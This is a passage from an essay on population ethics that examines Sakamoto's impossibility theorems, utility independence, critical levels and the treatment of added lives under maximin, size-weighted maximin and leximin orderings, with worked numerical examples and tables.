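The last condition permits ties, because if (5) is better than (3, 3), it requires only that adding the one person be at least as good as adding the two. The proof uses strong Pareto and continuity to rule out these ties. This gives utility independence, which conflicts with the remaining conditions.

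### Adding and removing unaffected people

Under utility independence, the ranking of two groups does not change when the same unaffected people join both. In symbols, v ≽ s if and only if (u, v) ≽ (u, s).

Sakamoto's Lemma 2 shows that this is equivalent to the strict way of avoiding the weak sadistic conclusion, on which adding people preserves both ties and strict rankings. The strict condition also lets us remove people shared by both populations. If (u, v) is at least as good as (u, s), then v is at least as good as s, because if s were better than v, adding u to both would make (u, s) better than (u, v).

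Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, call this condition existence independence. They use "utility independence" for a weaker condition, which allows the ranking to depend on the number of unaffected people but not on their welfare. In their example, a parent is at welfare level 6 and has a disabled child who will be at 0 without extra resources. The parent can use the resources to raise the child to 5, which gives (6, 5), or to have a second child at 6, which gives (6, 0, 6). Euclid, who died long ago, is equally well off either way, and the issue is whether his welfare should affect which outcome is better.

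| Euclid's level | Total utilitarianism | Average utilitarianism | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| left out | two children | one child | one child |
| 4 | two children | one child | one child |
| −10 | two children | two children | equally good |

Total utilitarianism meets utility independence, so Euclid's utility doesn't affect its ranking. Average utilitarianism reverses its ranking if his life was bad enough, and this reversal is an instance of the weak sadistic conclusion. Maximin never reverses its ranking, but it ranks the two outcomes as equally good if Euclid's utility was −10.

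Blackorby and colleagues favour independence partly for the practical reason that we know very little about how well off the long dead were. This argument has less force against maximin than against average utilitarianism. A parent who applies maximin to the family alone will never choose the worse outcome, because including Euclid can only turn the ranking into a tie. But the parent cannot tell whether the outcomes are tied without knowing how well off Euclid was.

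### Lemma 3: from ties to strict rankings

By Lemma 3, an ordering must meet utility independence if it meets strong Pareto and extended continuity and avoids the weak sadistic conclusion, even if only through ties. To see why, suppose an ordering ranks (5) above (3, 3) but ranks them as equally good once a person with utility 1 joins each, so that (5, 1) ∼ (3, 3, 1).

1. By continuity, lowering the 5 slightly still leaves a better group than (3, 3). Suppose that 4.9 is close enough, so that (4.9) ≻ (3, 3).
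2. Since the ordering avoids the weak sadistic conclusion, (4.9, 1) ≽ (3, 3, 1).
3. By strong Pareto, (5, 1) ≻ (4.9, 1).

By transitivity, (5, 1) is better than (3, 3, 1), so they cannot be equally good.

Strong Pareto only compares populations of the same size, so it cannot rank (5, 1) against (3, 3, 1) directly. It does rank (5, 1) above (4.9, 1), and continuity guarantees that a profile like (4.9, 1) lies between (5, 1) and (3, 3, 1).

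Utility independence also requires equally good groups to remain equally good when the same people join both. Sakamoto's proof covers only strict rankings, but continuity extends it to ties. If v and s are equally good, slightly raising everyone's utility in v makes v better than s, so adding the raised group to u is at least as good as adding s. As the raise shrinks to zero, continuity implies that (u, v) is at least as good as (u, s). The same argument with v and s exchanged gives the reverse, so (u, v) and (u, s) are equally good.

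This half of the proof needs only weak Pareto, so any ordering that meets weak Pareto and extended continuity and avoids the weak sadistic conclusion must preserve ties.

Blackorby and colleagues report a result that follows from Lemma 3. If an ordering meets strong Pareto, continuity, anonymity and independence, and every profile has a critical level, the ordering must be a form of critical-level utilitarianism, possibly one that gives more weight to the badly off. Together with the other conditions, strong Pareto therefore forces us to add up welfare, even though its demand about gains that harm nobody seems modest.

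### Theorem 4: from one critical level to all

Sakamoto's Theorem 4 shows that utility independence is incompatible with the remaining conditions. Suppose 2 is a critical level of (4, 6), so that (4, 6) ∼ (4, 6, 2).

1. Add a person at 10 to both. By independence, (4, 6, 10) ∼ (4, 6, 2, 10).
2. Remove the people at 4 and 6 from both. By independence again, (10) ∼ (2, 10), so 2 is also a critical level of (10). The same method works for any other profile.
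3. Keep adding people at 2. One person at 10 is as good as one person at 10 together with eighty people at 2.
4. Those 81 people have an average of just under 2.1. By minimal equity, 81 people at that average are at least as good, and 81 people at 2.1 are better still.

So 81 people at 2.1 are better than one person at 10. Similarly, adding a million people at 2 to a thousand people at 100 brings the average below 2.1, so 1,001,000 people at 2.1 are better than the original thousand. For any population of good lives, a large enough population at 2.1 is better, which is the weak repugnant conclusion. If the critical level were zero or negative, the same steps would work for any positive level, however low, and would lead to the original repugnant conclusion.

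The last step uses minimal increasing, which strong Pareto implies. Theorem 4 doesn't need continuity or any stronger efficiency condition, because it assumes independence from the start.

| | Theorem 4 | Theorem 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the weak sadistic conclusion | strict version, equivalent to independence | version that permits ties |
| Efficiency | minimal increasing | strong Pareto |
| Continuity | not needed | extended continuity |
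| Minimal equity | needed | needed |
| A critical level for some profile | needed | needed |
| Avoiding the weak repugnant conclusion | needed | needed |

An older impossibility theorem by Blackorby and colleagues includes a form of independence among its conditions. Sakamoto's Theorem 6 is more surprising because it doesn't assume independence.

### Where the proof fails for maximin

Maximin ranks (5) above (3), but it ranks (5, 1) and (3, 1) as equally good because the lowest level in both is 1. Maximin therefore violates independence, so some step in the proof of Lemma 3 must fail for maximin.

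The argument fails at the third step. Under maximin, (5) is better than (3, 3), and so is (4.9). Adding a person at 1 to (4.9) is at least as good as adding that person to (3, 3). But (5, 1) is not better than (4.9, 1). All three profiles that include the person at 1 are equally good, so there is no contradiction.

Without independence, a critical level of one profile need not be a critical level of another. Under maximin, adding the same people to two equally good groups keeps them equally good, but removing the same people from both may not. For example, 5 is a critical level of (3), since (3) ∼ (3, 5). Adding a person at 10 to both preserves the tie, so (3, 10) ∼ (3, 5, 10). Removing the person at 3 from both then leaves (10) and (5, 10). Maximin ranks (10) higher, so 5 is not a critical level of (10).

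In *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, Cato (2026) proves that a critical level spreads to everything else under full independence, and gives an example in which it does not spread under a weak version that permits ties. His example leaves most pairs of objects unranked, but the spread also fails under maximin, which ranks every pair.

Near the end of his paper, Sakamoto splits independence into a condition about ties, which maximin meets, and a condition about strict rankings, which it fails. He mentions that each condition leads to further results on its own, but omits those results as "not very fruitful".

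Maximin meets weak Pareto and the five conditions of Theorem 6 other than strong Pareto, so the theorem would be false if it assumed weak Pareto instead. Sakamoto's claim that the theorem needs strong Pareto depends on maximin, an ordering he declines to examine.

### Strong Pareto or independence?

This result might suggest that the impossibility comes from strong Pareto. The other five conditions are compatible with weak Pareto, so someone who doubts that gains to the best-off always make the world better could respond by giving up strong Pareto.

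But the problem could also be that the condition permitting ties is too weak. Someone who thinks it perverse to prefer adding a worse group to adding a better one will probably also object to ranking the two equally. If we strengthen the condition to exclude such ties, maximin no longer meets it, and Theorem 4 gives an impossibility without strong Pareto.

But this would be a large change, because the stronger condition is equivalent to independence. Many egalitarians reject independence because they think the value of adding someone can depend on how her life compares with other people's. They could still accept that adding the better group should never be worse.

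*Min, Max, and Sum* (Segal and Sobel 2001) studies a similar condition, partial separability, under which changing what two profiles have in common may turn a strict preference into indifference but may not reverse it. Segal and Sobel use this condition to characterize rankings by the minimum, the maximum, the sum, or combinations of these. All three simple rankings also avoid the weak sadistic conclusion, but each fails another condition of Theorem 6. Ranking by the sum implies the weak repugnant conclusion. Maximin violates only strong Pareto, while ranking by the maximum violates both strong Pareto and minimal equity, since it places (1, 9) above (5, 5).

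The two diagnoses are closer than they seem, because strong Pareto and independence are equivalent for continuous orderings that meet weak Pareto and avoid the weak sadistic conclusion. Weak Pareto ranks (5) above (4), since the only person is better off. If independence also holds, adding the same people to both profiles preserves this ranking, so a gain to one person is an improvement whoever else exists. Independence and weak Pareto therefore imply strong Pareto. Lemma 3 gives the converse for continuous orderings that avoid the weak sadistic conclusion.

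### Gains for almost everyone

Perhaps the theorem needs more than weak Pareto but less than strong Pareto. Economists have explored such intermediate conditions for infinite streams of welfare. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) describes varying the Pareto condition to find how weak it must be before a numerical function can represent an impartial ordering. We can ask a similar question about Lemma 3.

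Under a condition only slightly stronger than weak Pareto, a new profile is better if at least 99.9 per cent of people gain and nobody loses. This condition does not require us to treat a gain that goes only to the best-off person in a large population as an improvement.

Yet this condition is enough for Lemma 3 if we also assume anonymity. Suppose an ordering met the condition, avoided the weak sadistic conclusion and was continuous, but violated strong Pareto. Weak Pareto and continuity imply monotonicity, so the violation would have to be a tie. Suppose, for example, that (1, 2) and (1, 100) were equally good.

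1. Ties survive additions, so we can add another person at 2 to both profiles. This gives (1, 2, 2) ∼ (1, 100, 2).
2. Adding a person at 100 to the original pair gives (1, 100, 2) ∼ (1, 100, 100). By transitivity, (1, 2, 2) ∼ (1, 100, 100).
3. Continuing in this way, we find that one person at 1 and 999 people at 2 are exactly as good as one person at 1 and 999 people at 100.

But 99.9 per cent of people are better off in the second population and nobody is worse off, so the condition requires it to be better. The same argument works for any violation of strong Pareto and any percentage below 100. If more people are unaffected at the start, we add more people who gain.

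So Theorem 6 still holds if we add anonymity and replace strong Pareto with this much milder condition. Objecting to strong Pareto only over gains to a rich minority is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem. An ordering that avoids it as maximin does must sometimes count a change as no improvement even though almost everyone gains and no one loses.

A softened version of maximin ranks profiles by the average welfare of the worst-off 1 per cent, rounded up to a whole number of people. This ordering meets the 99.9 per cent condition, because when so many people gain, some of them must be among the worst-off 1 per cent afterwards. It also meets all the conditions of Theorem 6 except strong Pareto and avoiding the weak sadistic conclusion.

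The failure appears when we add people. In a population of two, the worst-off 1 per cent, rounded up, is one person, so (1.1, 2) is better than (1, 100). If we add 99 people at welfare level 100 to each population, each has 101 people and the worst-off 1 per cent becomes two people. Their average is 1.55 in the first population and 50.5 in the second, so the ranking reverses.

Another compromise would apply strong Pareto only when everyone has a life worth living. This might appeal to someone who thinks that gains to the better-off matter only when no one has a bad life. Sakamoto's proof still works within populations of good lives, as long as at least one of them has a positive critical level, and the weak repugnant conclusion concerns only populations of good lives.

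For example, suppose we rank populations by the product of everyone's levels if all are positive, and by the lowest level otherwise. This ordering is continuous, meets weak Pareto and avoids the weak sadistic conclusion. It also has a critical level of 1 for every population of good lives, since adding a person at level 1 leaves the product unchanged. But a thousand people at level 100 have a product of 10²⁰⁰⁰, and 6,644 people at level 2 have a larger one. Any population of good lives can be outweighed in this way, so the ordering implies the weak repugnant conclusion.

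### The cost of escaping through weak Pareto

Maximin is only one possible ordering that meets the theorem's conditions when weak Pareto replaces strong Pareto. A less extreme one might exist, but another result by Cato limits how much less extreme it could be.

The result concerns the idea that enough quality can outweigh any quantity. One such claim is that a thousand people at 100 are better than any number of people at 1. It seems reasonable to add that enough people at 1 are at least as good as one person at 100. Cato notes that the philosopher James Griffin's work contains a proposal of this kind for avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Cato proves that no complete and transitive ordering can satisfy both claims if replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

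To see why, suppose that 500 people at 1 are at least as good as one person at 100. We can then replace the thousand people at 100 one at a time, each with 500 people at 1, without ever making the population worse. The resulting 500,000 people at 1 are at least as good as the original thousand. This contradicts the claim that the thousand were better than any number of people at 1.

Every ordering that avoids Theorem 6 by satisfying weak Pareto instead of strong Pareto meets Cato's condition, because it avoids the weak sadistic conclusion and preserves ties. It also avoids the weak repugnant conclusion, so for any positive level, some population of good lives is better than any number of people at that level. We can raise everyone in that population to a single, higher level, which makes it better. By Cato's result, one person at the higher level is better than any number of people at the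 lower one.

This holds even if the lower level is already excellent. There must be some level, perhaps 1,000, at which a single life is better than billions of lives at 50. Under maximin, 50.1 is enough. A more moderate ordering could require a much higher level, but some level would still have to be enough.

### Low and high critical levels

We could also keep strong Pareto, accept the weak repugnant conclusion and try to make it harmless. In the example with a critical level of 2, a huge population at 2.1 can outweigh any number of superb lives. If the critical level were 50, only people above 50 could outweigh them, which is much less troubling.

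Sakamoto's Proposition 1 shows a drawback of a high critical level. If an ordering meets utility independence and minimal increasing, and some profile has a critical level c, then a population of any size at c is better than a population of any size at any lower level.

Independence makes c a critical level of every profile, so one person at c is exactly as good as a billion people at c. By minimal increasing, a billion people at c are better than a billion people slightly below c. So one person at c is better than a billion people slightly below c.

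If c is 50, one person at 50 is better than a billion people at 49.9. Sakamoto calls this the reversed repugnant conclusion with a critical level, and considers it terrible when the level is high. Lowering the level makes this conclusion less troubling but the weak repugnant conclusion more troubling. He does not prove that every level is unacceptable, and someone could argue that a moderate level makes both conclusions tolerable.

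Blackorby and colleagues defend critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level. They accept that it implies the original sadistic conclusion, and they consider independence more important than avoiding that conclusion. With a critical level of 10, for example, a billion people at 9.9 contribute −0.1 each, or −100 million in total. One person at −1,000 contributes only −1,010, so adding her is better than adding the billion. The ordering still avoids the weak sadistic conclusion, because it also ranks the billion people alone below the one person alone.

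Proposition 1 does not apply to maximin, because maximin violates independence. But maximin also ranks one person above a billion people who are slightly worse off, at every level of welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism does so at every level up to the critical level, but not at levels well above it, where adding people makes a population better. Its supporters can therefore limit the problem by choosing a low critical level.

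## What maximin says about adding people

Sakamoto rejects maximin mainly because it violates strong Pareto. But even someone who gave up strong Pareto could object to what maximin implies about adding people. It ranks one person at 10 above ten billion people at 9.99. It also implies that adding a person with a good life makes a population worse if everyone else is better off than she is, and that adding a person with a miserable life makes it neither better nor worse if someone else is already as badly off.

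Under plain maximin, adding someone is never an improvement, however happy she is. Sakamoto comes close to objecting to this when he calls it obviously "desirable to add new happy individuals to the world", provided their lives are good enough by existing standards.

### One person or ten billion

Asheim and Zuber's "reversed repugnant conclusion" is the claim that any number of people sharing a very high level of welfare would be worse than one person at a slightly higher level. Maximin and average utilitarianism both imply this because they ignore population size. Zuber cites a 2017 questionnaire study by the economist Dean Spears in which many people disagreed that only average welfare matters and thought population size was important in itself.

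Sakamoto uses the same name for a different claim, that many people with lives just below zero can be worse than a few people with terrible lives. Total utilitarianism implies this, since 10,001 people at −0.01 have a lower total than one person at −100. Maximin avoids it by ranking any number of people at −0.01 above one person at −100.

Concern for equality cannot explain why one person at 10 is better than ten billion at 9.99, because everyone within each population is equally well off. An egalitarian could reply that people who never exist have no complaint. If the one person is also among the ten billion, she loses 0.01 if the others are created, and nobody loses anything if they are not.

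This reply works only if she exists in both outcomes. If the two populations have no members in common, nobody is worse off in one than in the other, so the reply gives no reason to prefer the population of one, though maximin still ranks it higher.

A model by Zuber shows how this could affect a real decision. The present generation has a natural resource, and whatever it leaves unused grows and can support a next generation of any size. Suppose that using up the whole resource would give each person alive now 10 units, that one unit is enough for a neutral life, and that whatever is left for later doubles in value. Equal sharing then gives everyone about 6.7 units if the next generation is as large as the present one, and 10 if there is no next generation.

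Plain maximin recommends having no next generation. Zuber proves this in this model for any amount of the resource and any growth rate, because sharing with successors always lowers the highest level that everyone can have. Average utilitarianism recommends a next generation when its members can be made rich enough to raise the average.

The recommendation depends on counting only these two generations. If past lives also count and the worst life has already been lived, maximin ranks having a next generation and letting humanity die out as equally good.

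### Adding a good life

According to the mere addition principle, adding someone with a life worth living never makes a population worse if it affects nobody else. Maximin violates this principle, since it ranks (10) above (10, 5).

Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, opens with a simplified version of a paradox of Parfit's that shows why someone might give up the principle. It compares three futures, to which we can give these numbers:

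| Future | Population | Lowest level | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 people at 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Mixed | 1,000 people at 100 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1 | 1,100,000 |
| Large | 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2 | 2,002,000 |

Many people would judge the small future better than the large one. By mere addition, the mixed future is no worse than the small one, since it only adds lives worth living. The large future seems no worse than the mixed one, since it has the same number of people, more total welfare and no inequality. These three judgments are inconsistent, because the last two imply that the large future is at least as good as the small one.

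Maximin ranks the small future first, the large one second and the mixed one last, so it rejects only mere addition. Arrhenius notes that Parfit also rejected mere addition. Total utilitarianism accepts it and ranks the large future first.

Asheim and Zuber cite a more general result that the philosopher Erik Carlson proved in 1998. Mere addition, combined with a weak principle in favour of equality, leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion. That principle follows from the Pigou-Dalton condition, so anyone who accepts the condition and wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion has to give up mere addition. It would therefore be unfair to criticise maximin alone for violating mere addition.

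Maximin can count adding a person as a much larger loss than average utilitarianism does. Suppose one person at 1 joins ten billion people at 100. Average utilitarianism also counts this as a loss, but the average falls by only about 0.00000001. Under maximin, her arrival is exactly as bad as reducing all ten billion people to 1.

Zuber replies on behalf of egalitarians that adding a badly-off person to a well-off population may increase inequality, so the addition need not be an improvement. This is a reasonable ground for doubting mere addition, but it doesn't fit maximin very well. Adding a person at 1,000 to (10) creates far more inequality than adding a person at 9, yet maximin counts the first addition as neutral and the second as a loss. The person at 9 could perhaps complain of having less than someone else, but the person at 10 could then make the same complaint when the newcomer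 has 1,000.

The priority view, on which gains matter more the worse off the recipient is, doesn't support maximin here either. Arrhenius suspects that many apparent intuitions about equality are really about this kind of priority. But the priority view is about how to weigh gains and losses, and nobody loses when we add a person at 9 to (10).

Rules that reject mere addition often imply the sadistic conclusion. If adding a mediocre life is slightly bad, and the badness adds up, then adding enough such lives is worse than adding one life just below zero. Subramanian (2023) argues in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two "Despotic" Conclusions in Population Ethics* that this conclusion is less shocking than it sounds, since it merely ranks one bad addition as less bad than another. If so, avoiding it counts less in maximin's favor. Maximin avoids it only because the badness doesn't add up,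 so a million newcomers at 1 lower a population's ranking no more than one does.

### Adding a bad life

The negative mere addition principle requires that adding someone with a life not worth living always makes a population worse if nobody else is affected. Maximin gives this result when the newcomer is worse off than everyone else. But it ranks (−5) and (−5, −5) as equally good, and adding a million more people at −5 would make no difference. Adding someone at −4 to (−5) is also neutral.

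Zuber concedes that violating this principle is probably not a good feature. Concern for the worst-off makes the violation harder to defend, because the second person at −5 is also one of the worst-off. The lack of new inequality when she is added to (−5), which an egalitarian could point to, hardly makes it acceptable to create a miserable life.

A better reply is that correcting this fault would create another. Suppose we keep maximin for populations of equal size but rank (−5, −5) below (−5). Maximin ranks (−5, 100) and (−5, −5) as equally good, so (−5, 100) must also rank below (−5). Adding someone with an excellent life would then make the population worse, merely because someone else has a bad one. Treating both additions as neutral is arguably better.

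But this reply will persuade only those who already accept maximin for populations of equal size. Others can take it as a reason to reject maximin there too, since the problem arises from treating (−5, 100) and (−5, −5) as equally good. To solve this, Zuber replaces maximin with versions of leximin, which do meet the negative mere addition principle.

This is probably the most serious of the three problems in practice. Zuber notes that his maximin orderings meet the mere addition principle when nobody in the existing population has a life worth living. One person at or below zero is enough, because a newcomer above zero cannot lower the minimum. Since the worst life in history is presumably far below zero, adding a good life would probably never make the real population worse under maximin, but adding almost any miserable life would make no difference to its ranking either.

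### The despotism of the worst-off

Subramanian describes a related problem that arises even if nobody has a bad life. Suppose we can add either one person at 12 or a large group in which one person is at 11 and everyone else is at 1,000. By the "despotism of the worst-off", we must prefer to add the one person, because she is slightly better off than the worst-off member of the group.

Plain maximin implies this whenever everyone in the existing population is above 11. If someone in that population is at 11 or below, maximin ranks the two additions as equally good.

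Subramanian contrasts this with the "despotism of the best-off", which he attributes to critical-level utilitarianism. If the critical level is 10, ten billion people at 20 contribute a total of a hundred billion units, so adding one person who contributes more than that is better than adding all of them. Plain maximin often also favours adding the one person, even when that person is only slightly better off than each of the ten billion. If everyone in the existing population is above 20, adding one person at 21 is better than adding ten billion at 20.

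To avoid giving the best-off so much power, Subramanian considers rules that combine a critical level with a formula from the economist Anthony Atkinson. If z is the critical level, a person at u contributes

(u^λ − z^λ) / λ,

or ln(u/z) when λ is zero. The parameter λ is at most 1. When it is 1, the rule is critical-level utilitarianism, and lower values give more weight to the badly off.

His example compares people at 1.1 times the critical level with people at 10,001 times that level. If the critical level is 10, these levels are 11 and 100,010. The table shows roughly how many people at 100,010 would be as good as 100,000 people at 11.

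| λ | People at 100,010 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 49 |
| 0 | 1,035 |
| −1 | 9,092 |
| −10 | 61,446 |
| −50 | 99,148 |

These figures follow from the formula. Subramanian's table has small errors for λ = 0 and λ = −10, where it gives the equivalent of 1,004 and 61,500.

As λ falls without bound, the required number approaches 100,000. In the limit, the larger group is always better if everyone is above the critical level, and the level of welfare matters only when the groups are the same size. Subramanian finds this principle attractive, but he identifies the limit with maximin and concludes that accepting the principle means accepting the despotism of the worst-off.

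Plain maximin is not the limit of these rankings as λ goes to −∞. When λ is negative, we can rescale the contributions, without changing the ranking, so that a person at u contributes 1 − (z/u)^|λ|, where z is the critical level. If λ is −50, this is about 0.99 for someone at 11 and almost exactly 1 for someone at 100,010. As λ falls further, the contribution of anyone above the critical level approaches 1, so if everyone is above it, the total approaches the number of people. Plain maximin ignores that number. The limit therefore ranks two people at 11 above one person at 12, whereas maximin ranks the one person higher.

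The limit does give priority to the worst-off when populations are the same size, which may explain the confusion. But when their sizes differ, it is a critical-level version of leximin.

None of these rules implies the despotism of the worst-off as Subramanian defines it either, because he assumes that everyone added is above the critical level. Someone at 1,000 contributes more than the single person at 12, and everyone else in the larger group also contributes, so adding the larger group is better for every value of λ and in the limit. A similar despotism appears only if the worst-off newcomer is below the critical level. With a critical level of 10, adding one person at 9.1 is better in the limit than adding a person at 9 together with a billion people at 1,000.

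The objection still holds against plain maximin, which Arrhenius had earlier accused of "a dictatorship of the worst off". He imagines a vast population in which everyone is blissful except one person in terrible pain, and another in which everyone is in terrible pain, but slightly less than hers. Maximin ranks the second population higher.

To exclude such rankings, Arrhenius proposes that there is some number of people whose very large gains can always make up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off she is. But this implies that any number of terrible lives can be acceptable if they come with enough excellent ones, even when everyone could have had a barely good life instead. We can lower one person from a barely good life to a terrible one in many slight steps, each time raising enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones, and then repeat this for as many people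 as we like.

Maximin never permits this. Arrhenius does not find the implication clearly counter-intuitive, and cites the philosopher Alastair Norcross's example of speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives in the United States, but most people don't think it wrong to allow faster driving for convenience. The comparison is inexact because drivers accept a small risk to themselves in return for a benefit, whereas the people with terrible lives may get none.

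### Weighting the minimum by population size

Zuber's size-weighted maximin is meant to keep the priority of the worst-off while taking account of population size. To score a population of n people, we take its lowest welfare level e. If e is zero or negative, the score is e. If e is positive, we multiply it by a weight κₙ, which is 1 for one person and never falls as n grows.

If the weight for two people is 1.5, for example, (9.99, 9.99) scores about 15 and is better than (10), which scores 10. Plain maximin is the special case in which every weight is 1.

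Zuber's Theorem 2 shows that these are the only maximin orderings that give every profile a critical level of zero or higher and whose ranking never changes when everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same positive number.

The proof starts from the condition about critical levels, which ensures that one person at 10 is exactly as good as two people at some common level, say 6. By the condition about multiplication, one person at 5 is then as good as two people at 3, and the same ratio holds at every positive level. The weight for two people is therefore 10/6. We can find the weight for any other population size in the same way.

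Without the condition about multiplication, the effect of population size could depend on how well off people are. Zuber gives the example of an ordering that assigns a score of (1 + e)ⁿ − 1 to a population of n people whose lowest welfare level, e, is positive. The populations (3) and (1, 1) are equally good because both score 3. But if everyone's welfare doubles, the larger population becomes better, since (2, 2) scores 8 and (6) scores 6.

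Size-weighted maximin always avoids the sadistic conclusion, and it avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if the weights are bounded, meaning they never exceed some fixed ceiling (Proposition 2 in the same paper). The following table compares four ways of choosing the weights.

| Weight for n people | Ceiling | People at 1 needed to be better than ten people at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | no number is enough |
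| 1, 1.5, 1.75, and so on, halving the increase each time | 2 | no number is enough |
| square root of n | none | 100,001 |
| n | none | 1,001 |

A population of people at welfare level 1 can never score more than 2 if the ceiling is 2, however many people it contains. Without a ceiling, a large enough population can make up for its members' low welfare, as long as that welfare is positive.

But a ceiling also brings back something close to the reversed repugnant conclusion, because extra people matter less and less as the weights approach it. With the weights that start 1, 1.5, 1.75, ten people at 10 score about 19.9805, while any number of people at 9.99 score less than 19.98. Ten people at 10 are therefore better than any number at 9.99. If the weights rose more slowly, it would take more than ten people, but some number would always be enough.

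Size-weighted maximin still violates both addition principles. If the weight for two people is 1.5, adding a person at 8 to (10) is an improvement because it raises the score from 10 to 12. Adding a person at 6 instead lowers the score to 9, so mere addition fails. Negative mere addition fails as it does under plain maximin, since the weights apply only when the minimum is positive.

The weights make a large difference in Zuber's resource model. Suppose again that resources left for later double in value, and that welfare rises with consumption as in Zuber's numerical examples. If the weight is the number of people, a next generation is worthwhile once the present one could consume about 1.6 times the neutral amount by using up all the resources. If the weight is the fifth root of that number, the threshold is about 9.3 times the neutral amount. Plain maximin never recommends a next generation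 in this model.

Zuber also compares these rules with utilitarian ones that multiply average welfare by the same weights. In his examples, both recommend very similar population sizes. The recommended size of the next generation therefore depends far more on the weight given to the number of people than on whether the rule uses minimum or average welfare.

### The cost of counting numbers

Giving weight to population size has another drawback. Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on. These weights are bounded, so they avoid the repugnant conclusion. Suppose also that we can add either two people at 3 or one person at 5 to a population of one person at 10.

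| | Two people at 3 | One person at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| With a person at 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

The two people are better than the one person at 5 when each group is considered on its own, but adding the one person is better than adding the two. This is the weak sadistic conclusion. Plain maximin avoids it here because it ranks the person at 5 higher in both cases.

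The problem doesn't depend on this choice of weights. If the weights keep rising after two people, adding someone with a barely good life can reverse a ranking. With the weights that start 1, 1.5, 1.75, one person at 1,000 scores 1,000 and two people at 3 score 4.5. If we add a person at 1 to each, the minimum is 1 in both populations, so only their size affects the score. The population with the two people at 3 then scores 1.75, and the one with the person at 1,000 scores 1.5.

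If the weights rise from one person to two and then stay constant, an example like the one in the table always exists. Plain maximin is therefore the only size-weighted maximin that avoids the weak sadistic conclusion. Supporters who adopt any other weights so that the number of people matters give up one of the conditions of Sakamoto's Theorem 6, and their criterion still violates strong Pareto.

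## Restoring strong Pareto: leximin and rank-discounting

When the minimum is weighted by population size, the welfare of the people above it still doesn't count. Whatever weights Zuber's orderings use, (1, 2, 2) and (1, 100, 100) are equally good, because both have three people and a lowest level of 1. An ordering that meets strong Pareto has to respond to everyone's level, and it then cannot both be continuous and give absolute priority to the worst-off. Leximin gives up continuity, while rank-discounting gives up absolute priority by adding up everyone's welfare with less weight on people who rank higher.

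### Breaking maximin's ties

Leximin ranks (1, 100, 100) above (1, 2, 2) because the second worst-off person has 100 in the first profile and only 2 in the second. It also stops a long-dead person with the worst life in history from making all our options equally good. When leximin compares populations of the same size, we can leave out anyone whose level is the same in both without changing the ranking.

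A simpler repair is to compare the lowest levels and, if they are equal, the sums. This also ranks (1, 100, 100) above (1, 2, 2), but it disagrees with leximin about (1, 2, 100) and (1, 3, 4). Leximin ranks (1, 3, 4) higher because its second-lowest level is 3 rather than 2, but (1, 2, 100) has the larger sum, 103 rather than 8.

The rule "minimum first, then the sum" protects only the very worst-off. Suppose two people are at 1 and a hundred are at 100. Raising one of the two to 2 and taking 0.1 from each of the hundred leaves the minimum at 1 and lowers the sum by 9, so the change is worse under this rule. If the worst-off person is long dead, the rule ranks our options by total welfare alone. It meets anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance, so by Sakamoto's 2025 characterization of leximin it must violate his limit on sacrifice.

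Both repairs violate continuity. They rank (1, 1) below (1, 99), but raising both people's welfare in (1, 1) by any amount reverses the ranking. An error of a millionth in measuring the worst-off person's welfare can therefore outweigh a difference of 98 units for someone else. A small error can also change maximin's ranking, but only between profiles with nearly the same minimum, which are nearly equal in value under maximin.

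### Filling up the smaller population

Leximin compares people rank by rank, so it needs a further rule when the populations differ in size. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Leximin population ethics*, characterized critical-level leximin, which adds imaginary people at a fixed critical level to the smaller population until the sizes match. If the level is 10, we compare (100) with (11, 11) by comparing (10, 100) with (11, 11). Here (11, 11) is better because its worst-off person is at 11 rather than 10.

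Their main axioms are Hammond equity, which gives priority to the worse-off, and independence of the utilities of the dead, under which the welfare of people who have died does not affect how we rank the options still open. They also characterized positional-extension leximin, which allows critical levels to vary, but argued that a fixed level is more ethically attractive.

Critical-level leximin ranks any population of people with excellent lives below a population with one more person in which everyone is barely above the critical level. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, describe this as a more extreme version of the weak repugnant conclusion. If the critical level is 10, a billion people at 1,000 are worse than a billion and one people at 10.01. Critical-level utilitarianism also lets numbers outweigh quality, but it would take more than 99 trillion people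 at 10.01 to outweigh the billion at 1,000.

Concern for the worst-off cannot justify this ranking, because everyone in the smaller population is at 1,000 and the person at 10, whose low level decides the comparison, does not exist.

However, critical-level leximin meets utility independence, which maximin fails. Unlike critical-level utilitarianism with a positive level, it also avoids the original sadistic conclusion, since it ranks adding people with positive utility strictly above adding people with negative utility. If the level is 10, for example, it ranks adding a million people at 5 above adding one person at −1, because the lowest newcomer is better off.

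### Leximin without imaginary people at a fixed level

Asheim and Zuber also formalize a version of leximin that Arrhenius suggested. It compares the two populations rank by rank, starting with the worst off, and the first difference decides which is better. If there is no difference at any rank they share, it compares the wellbeing of the extra people in the larger population with a critical level.

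Sakamoto uses another version in his Theorem 5. It adds people to the smaller population, at that population's highest level, until the two populations are the same size. For example, it compares (5) with (5, 6) by comparing (5, 5) with (5, 6). The table compares the three versions, using a critical level of 10 for the two that need one.

| Comparison | Filled at the critical level | Arrhenius's version | Filled at own highest level |
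|---|---|---|---|
| (100) or (11, 11) | (11, 11) | (100) | (100) |
| (20) or (20, 20) | (20, 20) | (20, 20) | equally good |
| (20) or (15, 20) | (15, 20) | (20) | (20) |
| (20) or (5, 20) | (20) | (20) | (20) |

The versions also have opposite implications for how many people to create. Suppose a fixed stock of goods is available and nobody exists yet. Asheim and Zuber point out that under Arrhenius's version it is best to create a single person, because that gives the worst-off person the most. Under critical-level leximin, it is better to keep creating more people as long as each can have a life above the critical level.

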